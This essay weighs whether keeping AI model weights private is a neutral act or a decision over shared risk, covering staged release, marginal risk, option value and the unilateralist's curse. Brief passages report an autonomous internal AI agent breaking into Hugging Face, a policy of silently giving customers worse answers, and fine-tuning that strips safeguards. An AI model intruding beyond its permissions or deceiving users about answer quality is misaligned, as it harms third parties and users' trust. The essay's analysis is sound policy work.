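# Whether withholding AI model weights is a decision over shared risk

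## Ways to release or withhold a model, and the question at issue

A company that has trained an AI model must decide who else may use it and on what terms. Some developers put the model on the internet for anyone to download. Others keep it on their own computers and sell access, share it with a few chosen partners, or allow no outside use. Publishing a powerful model is dangerous because the developer cannot control what strangers do with it, and the people harmed by misuse had no part in the decision. People disagree about whether keeping the model private leaves everyone else's situation unchanged, as it appears to. Withholding it may protect some people from misuse while depriving others of a tool they could have used, including to defend themselves, and few people in either group had any say.

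### What the weights are

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than a hundred experts, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file costs almost nothing by comparison. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code.

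Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer. The developer cannot suspend their account or see their questions, and a hospital can keep its patients' records on its own machines. But the hardware may be expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, at eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total, excluding servers and electricity. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 such chips for Kimi K3, which it published in July 2026. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that many people who can download Kimi K3 therefore cannot use it. Other strong models need much less hardware. Patience (2026) reports in *Edition 15* of a newsletter on the AI industry that Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers.

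The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means briefly training it further on selected examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, but it can also remove safeguards. A model declines to help with a weapon or a cyberattack because its developer trained it to, and often because separate filters screen its inputs and outputs. Someone with the weights can run the model without the filters, train the refusals away, and pass the altered copy to people who lack the skill to do this themselves. Even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

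Lastly, some research into why a model behaves as it does requires examining its weights and the patterns of activity they produce, and a service that only returns answers provides neither.

### From internal use to download

The most closed option is internal use, where only the developer's staff run the model. An internal model may still affect outsiders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for other developers. According to Commey, OpenAI's investigation found that the main driver of the intrusion was one of OpenAI's own internal research models, which the company was testing with reduced safeguards.

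Under selective access, the developer or a government chooses which organisations may use the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from general release because of cybersecurity concerns. Hosted access is much wider, since members of the public can use the model through the developer's own service, either in a chat application or through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which gives them some of the control they would have if they held the weights.

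The next option is to make the weights downloadable, with or without conditions. Meta published Llama 3.1 under its own licence, while the Chinese company DeepSeek chose the short, permissive MIT licence for its R1 model, as *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue someone who breaks its terms, but no way to switch off that person's copy.

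"Withholding" a model can therefore mean refusing to publish its weights, refusing to sell its use to the public, or refusing access even to chosen partners. Arguments about withholding easily go wrong because the word covers both a company that sells hosted access to millions of people and one that keeps its model entirely in-house. Customers of a hosted model get most of its practical use, and criminals among them may get some too, though the developer can monitor them. If the developer withholds the model altogether, neither group can use it.

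Most closed developers withhold the weights and sell access to their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models from 2025. Developers offered 45 of them through an API, the most common method, followed by open weights with no restrictions on use. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and keeps their weights private. OpenAI does the same with its most capable models, though it has published the weights of some others. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that both companies, like Google, still depend on selling access to closed models. Commercial interest and caution both favor withholding weights at these companies, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which motive explains the decision.

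A developer can also use more than one release policy. Meta released a closed model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026 and published the weights of Muse Spark Open three days later. Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen models and also sells hosted access to them, and IBM does the same with its Granite family. The policy for a single model can change too. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, and released its largest version 264 days later, by Commey's count. Moonshot sold hosted access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights.

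### What a developer can take back

A developer that sells only hosted access to a model can publish the weights later, but once it has published them it cannot go back to hosted access only. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" for this reason. They are not hostile to openness, since Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, publishes frontier weights itself.

Zhang (2026) writes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that, as long as the weights stay private, a developer can update the safety filters, watch how people use the model, cut off a customer, or shut the system down. Once strangers have the weights, the developer can no longer do any of this to their copies. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think holds back many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can find a copy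 elsewhere. A repaired version helps only where people choose to install it.

The asymmetry is real, but theft and delay complicate it. A developer that withholds its weights may still have them stolen, which would carry much the same risks as publishing them. Bengio and colleagues cite research that suggests AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers, although they knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Publishing later also cannot make up for lost time. If a developer holds back a model in March and publishes it in December, others will still have gone without it for nine months. That may matter very little, but it may matter a great deal to someone who was under attack in June.

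### Marginal risk

How bad an irreversible release is depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provided a framework for analysing the marginal risk of open models, and found that there was too little research at the time to determine how large that risk was.

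Suppose criminals carry out ten successful attacks a year using search engines and models already available. A developer publishes a new model, and the number rises to eleven. The marginal risk of the release is one attack a year, even if the criminals used the new model in all eleven.

OpenAI reasoned this way before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with closed models and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers. According to Zhang, the larger gpt-oss model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical know-how in biology, and other open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI's researchers still concluded, on Zhang's account, that the release could add new capability in biology.

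Small increases in risk also add up. If each new release raises the number of attacks by a tenth, the first takes the yearly figure from ten to 11, which may seem tolerable, but the eighth takes it above 21. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against using existing models as the only standard of comparison for this reason, and is especially critical of a developer that judges each open release against its own previous one.

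A single figure for marginal risk also hides who gains. Commey works it out group by group. Let $q_i$ stand for how useful the model is to group $i$, and $\lambda_i$ for the yearly rate at which that group would find an adequate substitute if the developer withheld the model. By time $t$, publication has added on average

$$q_i e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

to the group's capability: the usefulness of the model, multiplied by the chance that the group would still be without a substitute. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, the attackers would have a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute and the defenders a 50 per cent chance, so if the model is equally useful to both, publication adds more to the defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have hardly any other source, would gain nearly the full amount. Commey chose these rates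 to show how the mechanism works and did not measure them; with other rates the attackers gain most. But the formula also applies in reverse. Whatever publication would add to a group is what withholding keeps from it.

### Harming, allowing and choosing

Philosophers have long distinguished between doing harm and allowing it, a distinction that seems to fit this situation. Someone who pushes a swimmer's head under water and drowns him does harm, while someone who sees a swimmer in trouble and has a rope but does not throw it allows harm. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, see no moral difference in itself between the two. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that nearly everyone who rejects consequentialism thinks doing harm is worse.

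The difference between doing harm and allowing it does not always match the difference between acting and staying still, so publishing a model's weights isn't necessarily doing and withholding them isn't necessarily allowing. In Philippa Foot's example, an actor spoils a play by failing to turn up, and the ruined evening looks like the actor's doing even though the actor stayed at home. In Jonathan Bennett's example, a donor telephones a lawyer to cancel a regular payment and so lets a starving child die. The donor acts, but seems to allow the death rather than cause it. Philosophers disagree about both cases, but the cases are enough to show that we can't classify withholding just by asking whether the developer did anything. A developer that withholds weights still guards the file, writes the terms of service and turns people away.

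Publication does not fit the push very well either. A developer that publishes weights usually carries out no attack but supplies means that someone else may use, and many philosophers treat enabling harm in this way as a separate category. Even if a release only makes harm more probable, that alone does not distinguish it from doing harm, because a poisoner whose dose had a one-in-five chance of failing has still killed the victim if it works.

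The debate over withheld models mixes three questions: whether withholding is a choice, whether it is a way of harming people, and whether it changes other people's risk enough that the developer owes them a justification. Withholding is clearly a choice when a developer could publish a model and no law forbids it, and companies such as Meta visibly make different choices for different models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes even the best-known proposals for graded release as decisions that a developer makes about its own interface.

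Very little follows from that answer, because people often choose not to give things away and mostly owe nobody an explanation. The real dispute is over harm and justification, and a decision can need justifying even if it harms no one. For example, a town council that owns one movable flood barrier might set it up on the east bank of the river. This does not flood the west bank, and the river may stay low all year. But flooding is a shared risk, one that many people bear and most of them did not choose, and the council has made a decision over shared risk because its choice changes how that risk is distributed. People on the west bank could fairly ask for the council's reasons without accusing it of harming them.

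They would also have to state their baseline, the situation they are comparing their position with. The west bank has lost nothing compared with a town that has no barrier, but it has lost its protection compared with a town that has the barrier on their side. A withheld model raises the same difficulty. If attackers have gained nothing in the meantime, a defender without the weights is no worse off than before the developer trained the model, but is worse off than if the developer had published it and the defender could use it. Hosted access complicates the comparison further because it has already changed what the developer's customers can do, and some of those customers may be the people the defender is worried about.

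## The view that withholding is the default and release needs the justification

If the right baseline is the world before the developer trained its model, keeping the weights private takes nothing from anyone, and only publishing them needs justification. Many people who work on AI risk take roughly this position. They think a developer should keep the weights private until it has good evidence that publishing them is safe.

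### From a warning to a procedure

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early case for this view. They accepted that openness had so far done much more good than harm for most software and most AI, and thought that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. But they argued that some of the models developers would probably build soon would be so risky that they should not be opened, "at least not initially".

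Seger and colleagues mainly criticised the analogy with open-source software. Publishing code tends to help defenders more than attackers, because when an outsider finds a flaw, someone can usually write a patch. They doubted that this would hold for powerful models. Finding a model's flaws takes a lot of time and money, and the fix is often unclear, while attackers can remove the safeguards and train in new abilities. But they expected some dangerous models to become safe to publish later, as society's defences improved.

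People worry most about biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even if everything went well. Giving defenders the same model wouldn't close that gap.

By January 2025, the voluntary guidelines in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, had turned the warning into a procedure. It is meant for any developer that plans to publish a model close to the most capable of its day. The developer should first offer the model through its own service or to selected users. It should publish the weights only after enough time has passed without substantial harm and it is confident that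 it can manage the risks. The most capable models should get the longest and deepest testing, because their dangerous abilities may take the longest to show up. This is known as staged release, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends much the same sequence.

Barrett and colleagues don't say how long is long enough to host a model before publishing its weights. They mention that xAI hosted Grok-1 first, but they did not know what safety testing xAI had done before it published the weights. A developer can host a model first without learning much from doing so.

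The 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues is more favorable to openness but still requires developers to justify release. A developer publishes the weights of a model in the green zone, restricts or stages the release in the yellow zone, and suspends it in the red zone. To put a model in the green zone, the developer must judge that the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that someone has deliberately stripped of safeguards. It must also set its danger thresholds lower than it would for a hosted model, because hobbyists, professional teams and well-funded attackers all get the same file. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, starting with testing by vetted security partners, then widening hosted access, and publishing the weights after it had finished its evaluations.

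The strength of the default matters most when evidence is lacking. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only if there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks, so a lack of such evidence counts against release. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for a cost-benefit analysis of each release and rules out publishing any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, but sets no general default for other models.

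Amodei argues instead that governments should require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and that the tests should settle whether a given open model is more dangerous (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). He did not sign a recent letter from Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, but he denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His position isn't quite a presumption in favour of withholding, because closed models would have to pass too. But it leaves open what should happen to the weights if the tests are inconclusive, which is the case a default is meant to settle.

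### No duty to supply

The simplest argument for withholding as the default rests on ordinary morality and needs no forecast about AI. Suppose a locksmith builds a machine that opens every lock in town. Few people would think she had to hand out copies. If she handed them out and a wave of burglaries followed, people would rightly want an explanation. But if she keeps the machine in her workshop, her neighbours' doors are as secure as before, so she owes them nothing. Nobody has a general duty to supply others with what they have built, and a developer that trained a model at its own expense seems to be in the same position as the locksmith.

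The argument works even if the machine is harmless, and whatever her motives are. Seger and colleagues noted that some large labs had restricted access to their models partly out of competitive concern. That would not count against the argument, since people may keep their own things for selfish reasons.

This view assumes that the developer owns the weights as fully as the locksmith owns her machine, which not everyone accepts. It also allows for emergencies. If a child were trapped behind a locked door in a burning house, the locksmith ought to bring her machine, but she would only have to open the door, not publish the machine's plans.

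The locksmith's right to keep the machine to herself does not cover using it on other people. Suppose she rents it out by the hour to anyone who signs a form, or tests it on her neighbours' doors at night. If the neighbours complain, she can truthfully reply that she has no obligation to give them a machine of their own, but their complaint is about what she is doing with hers.

Most closed developers are like the locksmith who rents, since their models already affect people who never agreed to it, such as job applicants whose letters are sorted by a customer's software. A developer that gives no outsiders access to its model has a much better claim to have left everyone alone, but only if the model is idle. OpenAI's internal research model, for example, had no outside users when it broke into Hugging Face.

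This reply shows that the neighbours may ask the locksmith to check her customers, pay for the damage or stop renting out the machine. It doesn't show that she must give everyone a machine, any more than a careless car-hire firm must give away its cars. Her renting would support a duty to publish only if the neighbours would be safer with copies, perhaps because they could find out which of their locks were weak. That is a factual question, and the answer may differ between locks and viruses. The no-duty argument therefore gives a developer good grounds for refusing to hand over the weights, but it doesn't support a claim by a company that sells hosted access that it has left other people's risks unchanged.

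### Waiting to find out

A developer could also defend waiting by its consequences. It can publish the weights later but can never take them back once they are public, so waiting keeps both choices open. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that publishing its model would turn out well, with a net benefit to the world of 10 units, and a 20 per cent chance that it would turn out badly, with a net loss of 30. Publishing today is then worth

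$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-30) = 2.$$

That is better than never publishing, which is worth nothing. But now suppose the developer could wait until it knew which kind of model it had, and publish only a good one. If the delay loses $d$ units of the benefit, waiting is worth

$$0.8 \times (10 - d),$$

which is more than 2 as long as $d$ is less than 7.5. The developer should wait even if the delay uses up almost three quarters of the benefit, although publishing today looked worthwhile. What it gains is the chance to avoid the bad outcome, which was costing it 6 units on average.

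Hosted access improves this trade-off. Customers get part of the benefit while the weights are withheld, which makes $d$ smaller, and the developer can watch how they use the model. A developer that withholds the model altogether loses more of the benefit and has fewer people to learn from. This is a good reason for the hosted stage that Barrett and colleagues recommend. It also means that an argument for delaying the release of the weights doesn't automatically support withholding all access to the model.

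The calculation depends heavily on two assumptions: that the developer learns something by waiting, and that nobody else publishes an equally capable model during the wait. If the developer learns nothing, it faces the same gamble a year later with less to gain, and publishing then is worth only $2 - 0.8d$. If someone else is certain to publish, any bad outcome happens whether or not the developer waits, and waiting is again worth only $2 - 0.8d$ at best. In either case, the developer would have done better to publish at once.

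Real cases fall somewhere in between. Let $s$ be the chance that the wait would expose a bad model, and $r$ the chance that somebody else publishes its equal anyway. If the delay costs the same in every case, waiting beats publishing today only when

$$d < 7.5 \times s(1 - r).$$

If both chances are one half, the limit on $d$ falls from 7.5 to just under 1.9, so a delay that was easy to justify under ideal conditions may now be a mistake.

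There is reason to think $s$ is often low. A year of hosted access without incident is weak evidence about what will happen after publication, because hosted customers use the model with its safeguards on and the developer watching. Seger and colleagues warned that safe behaviour under restricted access may not last once anyone can alter the model. To find out, the developer has to try to misuse its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but few developers do this. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and checked them against 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Developers had followed all four practices for only one family, and none of them for most families. Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 for eleven days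 before publishing it, which was a staged release of a sort but left little time to discover anything its own tests had missed.

The value of $r$ depends on what competitors release. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes the same objection to restrictions in general, arguing that restricting one company's model may affect only who can get a capability easily rather than control the capability itself. Whether that is right for a particular model depends on how far it is ahead of the open ones.

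Waiting might still be worthwhile if it taught the developer nothing, because other people could use the time to prepare. Commey models a window in which selected defenders get the model before everyone else. The window does its job only if the defenders have their protection in place before attackers obtain an equivalent model and before the public release. If defenders complete this work at a yearly rate $\mu$, attackers find a substitute at a yearly rate $\lambda$, and the window lasts $\tau$ years, the chance of success is

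$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda)\tau}\right).$$

The fraction is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit, and the bracket is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. In one of Commey's examples, the defenders need two years on average and the attackers three months. A one-year window then succeeds about 11 per cent of the time, and removing the time limit would barely improve the odds, to one in nine. With Commey's illustrative starting values, about five months for the defenders and a year for the attackers, a one-year window would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. So a long wait does little good if the defenders are slow, and announcing a twelve-month delay doesn't show that anyone will be safer at the end of it.

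Even a developer that estimated all these numbers well might weigh them in favor of its own business, because most of the harm and lost benefit would fall on others. When release is delayed, people who would have used the weights lose the benefit, while a company that sells hosted access may earn more for as long as they have no alternative. A company that gives its weights away to win users has the opposite bias, since most of the 30 units of harm would fall on strangers. In Commey's model, a private developer counts its whole profit but only a share of the harm.

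### When the most optimistic holder decides

Even if every developer cares only about the common good, a problem remains when several of them hold equally capable models. It gives each developer a reason to hesitate to release that doesn't depend on its own evidence.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, illustrate the curse with the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. His decision was enough to cause this damage, however many other people had decided against importing rabbits.

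The mathematics is short. Suppose $N$ developers hold equivalent models, and publishing any one of them would have the same true value $V$ for the world. Nobody knows $V$. Each developer makes an estimate, which equals $V$ plus some random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If $V$ is negative, a developer publishes by mistake whenever its error is large enough to push the estimate above zero. Call the chance of this $p$. The chance that a given developer holds back is then $1 - p$, and if their errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is $(1 - p)^N$. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

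$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

Suppose a model's release would be harmful, with $V = -1$, and developers' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would publish the model if its error were more than one standard deviation too high, so $p$ is about 0.16. The probability $P$ that at least one developer publishes it is about 0.58 with five developers and 0.82 with ten. The developers in these groups are no more reckless or worse informed than the single developer, but the model is released if even the most optimistic of them decides to publish.

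The same arrangement almost never prevents a good release. If the true value were +1, the model would stay private only if all five developers were too pessimistic at once, and the chance of that is about one in ten thousand. Bostrom and colleagues call this lopsidedness the unilateralist's curse.

One remedy is for each developer to release a model only if its estimated value exceeds a threshold set above zero. For a simple case in which good and bad initiatives are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. If four developers adopt the threshold of 1, the chance that any of them publishes a model worth -1 falls from about 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. However, the chance that they all withhold a model worth +1 rises from almost zero to about 6 per cent. This is probably the best argument for making withholding the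 default, since it gives even a developer that believes its model is safe a reason to discount its own judgement.

The developers could also pool their evidence, hold a vote or defer to some institution. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year. But such an agreement fails if one capable party doesn't join. National laws may just recreate the problem between countries, because the most permissive country then decides. Even AI companies have no shared standard, and Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

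The figure of 0.58 probably overstates the problem for AI in one respect. Developers read the same research and run many of the same tests, so their errors are not independent. If all five always made the same mistake, $P$ would fall to 0.16, the same as for a single developer. The curse also matters little once somebody has published a model. Withholding a second model of the same ability may reduce risk very little, because the first release has already made that ability available.

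A more basic objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession about the historical record to reject their conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that if earlier societies were too deferential, a bias towards acting alone would have helped to correct that. AI companies don't look especially deferential, but those that profit from closed models have their own reasons to withhold weights, so it isn't obvious which way the industry's bias needs correcting.

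### When any one party can say no

The opposite problem arises when everyone must agree. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a resolution. Suppose five parties must all approve the publication of a model whose true value is +1, and they make the same random errors as before. Each wrongly objects with a probability of 0.16, so the chance that at least one blocks the release is again about 0.58. Because the most pessimistic party now decides, telling everyone to be more cautious would make this worse, and the right advice is to object less readily.

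Which of the two problems a developer faces depends on who else can publish and who can stop it. A developer faces neither if it alone has a model of a certain ability and nobody can stop it from publishing. It has a 16 per cent chance of publishing the harmful model and the same chance of withholding the good one. It may still have strong reasons for caution, such as the size of the possible harm or the value of waiting, but it can't appeal to the curse, because no rival that is less careful can overrule its decision to withhold.

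If several developers have equal models and each can publish freely, the unilateralist's curse applies in full, and no developer has a veto, because none can keep the capability from the public by refusing to release it. A developer that refuses only ensures that any release is not its own. The curse also applies to hosted access, but more mildly, since a company can close a service that turns out to be dangerous.

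The veto problem arises when one model needs several approvals, for example from a company's safety team, its board and a government regulator. If each body also treats withholding as the default, the combined effect may be much more cautious than any of them intended. Vetoes can still be useful when there are many holders. Suppose each of five developers needs three independent approvals before it can publish. The chance that at least one publishes a model worth -1 falls to about 2 per cent, while the chance that at least one publishes a model worth +1 is still about 99 per cent. Three people in the same company who have read the same test report will be much less independent than this example assumes, so the real figures would be worse.

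## The view that withholding is an active choice with its own losers

The no-duty argument and the argument for waiting both assume that a private model leaves other people roughly where they were. Critics of closed development disagree, arguing that a developer that keeps its weights private is deciding who may use a powerful technology, and that some of the people it excludes are worse off as a result.

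### From Howard's essay to the July 2026 letter

An early full statement of this view is Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, was responding to a white paper's proposal for government safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences for their developers. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, since nobody can guarantee that it will never be used for harm. To rule out misuse, a developer would have to stop everyone else from using the model directly and offer them only a narrow service. But the developer's own staff could still fine-tune the full model, study its inner workings and use it to build better models, so their lead over everyone else would grow.

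Howard did not expect outsiders to accept this. He predicted that rich companies and governments would spend about $100 million to train their own models, while criminals would obtain copies through bribery, blackmail or theft. His "haves" therefore include organised crime as well as big business. His "have-nots" are mostly law-abiding people who can't afford to train a model, and he was counting on them to spot threats and build defences. The argument is more about who a restriction shuts out than how many. It also depends on a forecast, and as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues still knew of no publicly confirmed theft of the kind Howard feared. He was also arguing against a law that would have bound every developer, whereas one company's decision to withhold leaves others free to publish.

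By July 2026 the complaint had shifted towards who had the authority to decide. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepted that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he objected that a handful of private companies were deciding who could work with it. His example was an Anthropic policy that allowed the company to give worse answers, without telling them, to customers who appeared to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski objected less to the policy itself than to the fact that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He thinks a company that controls access to the most advanced models can start to see its role as governing the technology as well as building it.

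Konwinski's example is about hosted access. Nobody running their own copy of a model could have received these silently worsened answers, which is a reason to want the weights, although notifying customers would also have ended the secrecy. Konwinski wants universities, companies and public funders to build a research commons with its own computing power, so that scientists can work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He doesn't conclude that companies must publish everything.

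On 24 July, 25 companies publicly supported open weights in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter hosted by Microsoft. Fortune (2026) described it as the work of a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, noted that reports of a revived push in the Trump administration to ban Chinese models had appeared four days before the letter. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

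Microsoft and the other signatories denied that closed models are safe by default. Attackers can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If society depends on only a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure. The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and altered copies are hard to trace. But they wanted any protections to address demonstrated harms, and they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

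The signatories addressed all of this to governments. They asked Washington not to restrict open models prematurely but did not ask any company to publish one, so OpenAI and Google could sign while keeping their best models closed. Mozilla, another signatory, reported in September in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington had since debated a ban and decided against it.

The view also has supporters outside the industry. Writing for the digital-rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) argues in *Openness in AI development* that openness can give people more agency over AI. An essay in the Journal of Democracy, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, presents open models as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. A hosted service may be a poor substitute for activists if their government can block it. Kelkar (2026) is more doubtful about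 who would gain. In *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, he argues that the earlier open-source software movement promised freedom to computer users but delivered it to developers instead.

### What the developer goes on doing

A company might train a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and announce that it will keep the weights private. Its engineers could then use the model to find and fix flaws in the company's own code and to help build the next model. The company might offer access to several large banks, turn down a group of rural hospitals because it has no time to vet them, and forbid customers to train competing models on the model's answers.

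Critics would say that this company isn't abstaining from anything. It created a new ability by training the model and now uses it, so keeping the weights private does not preserve a world in which nobody has that ability. The company also chooses who else may have it and sets the terms for what they can do with it. Its choices make the banks harder to attack, and criminals who can no longer get into a bank may try a hospital. The hospitals' patients had no say in this. The company has therefore made a decision over shared risk, and it owes those patients reasons for it just as it would if it had published the weights.

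How much of this applies depends on the kind of withholding. A company that shares its model with nobody picks no customers and sets no terms, so critics can object only to its own use of the model and to what everyone else goes without. It could avoid the first objection only by never running the model, and hardly anyone would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model they never use. The charge of favouritism is strongest against a developer that shares its model with a few organisations, even though sharing it with nobody leaves more people without it.

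The argument does not by itself justify publishing the weights, because the hospitals would have much less to complain about if the company let them use the model through its service. They would still need the weights if they objected to depending on the company, which could raise its price or cut them off next year. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, calls this dependence "digital feudalism" and imagines small businesses and public agencies renting their ploughs from a few large firms.

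The commentary also reverses the burden of proof that Özcan and colleagues place on release. It proposes that governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if evidence makes them confident that it poses an unacceptable risk they cannot reduce more cheaply. AI Frontiers does concede that restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic measurably lower several kinds of risk, and would accept compulsory outside evaluations before release. But a burden of proof on a government that forbids publication doesn't automatically fall on a company that declines to publish, just as an author needs no reason to leave a manuscript unpublished. To apply that burden to the company, critics have to show that it is doing more than declining to publish, which is why its continued use of the model and its choice of customers matter so much.

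### Omission bias

If the critics are right that withholding is a choice that leaves some people worse off, omission bias may partly explain why so many people see it as doing nothing. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an act more severely than equal or greater harm from a failure to act.

*Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes an experiment the pair had published four years earlier. They asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children, and participants stated the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10. Most participants gave a figure well below 9. These reluctant participants averaged about 5, and some would accept no risk at all. At a vaccine death rate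 of 6 in 10,000, the average reluctant parent would refuse, although refusing adds four deaths for every 10,000 children.

A developer may face a similar comparison between the attacks that criminals would carry out with published weights and the attacks that defenders would fail to stop without them. People can trace the first kind to the release, but few victims of the second would connect their loss with a model they had never heard of. The law can add to this difference. Baron and Ritov observe that American law held drug companies liable for harm from well-made compulsory vaccines, but not for harm from failing to produce a vaccine. A developer's lawyers could easily see publication as the dangerous option even when withholding would harm the public more.

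The evidence for omission bias is fairly good but uneven. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), with some indication of publication bias. The effect was stronger for moral judgement and blame than for decisions, so the bias may affect how the public judges AI companies more than what those companies do. People also seem less prone to the bias when they choose for others. Scientific American reported on an online study in which 2,400 people imagined a flu with a 10 per cent chance of causing death and a vaccine with a 5 per cent chance. Those playing a parent, a doctor or a medical director were more likely to choose the vaccine than those deciding for themselves. An AI developer is more like the medical director than the patient, but the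 volunteers, unlike a developer, faced no risk of being sued.

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, challenge the standard reading of the vaccine studies, which is that the reluctant parents were biased. Baron and Ritov call the tendency a bias because it stops people from achieving their goals, which is persuasive if the goal is simply that fewer children die. But someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die may refuse the vaccine on principle. A developer with the same belief may prefer withholding even if it expects slightly more harm overall. That would be a moral judgement that many philosophers share. The experiments help explain why withholding feels neutral, but they can't show that the feeling is mistaken.

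### Status quo bias and the reversal test

People also tend to prefer things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. It cites a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable power than the other. Researchers asked each group to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the high-reliability group, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the low-reliability group, 58.3 per cent kept their service and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. It is hard to believe that most customers in each group happened to have the service that suited them best.

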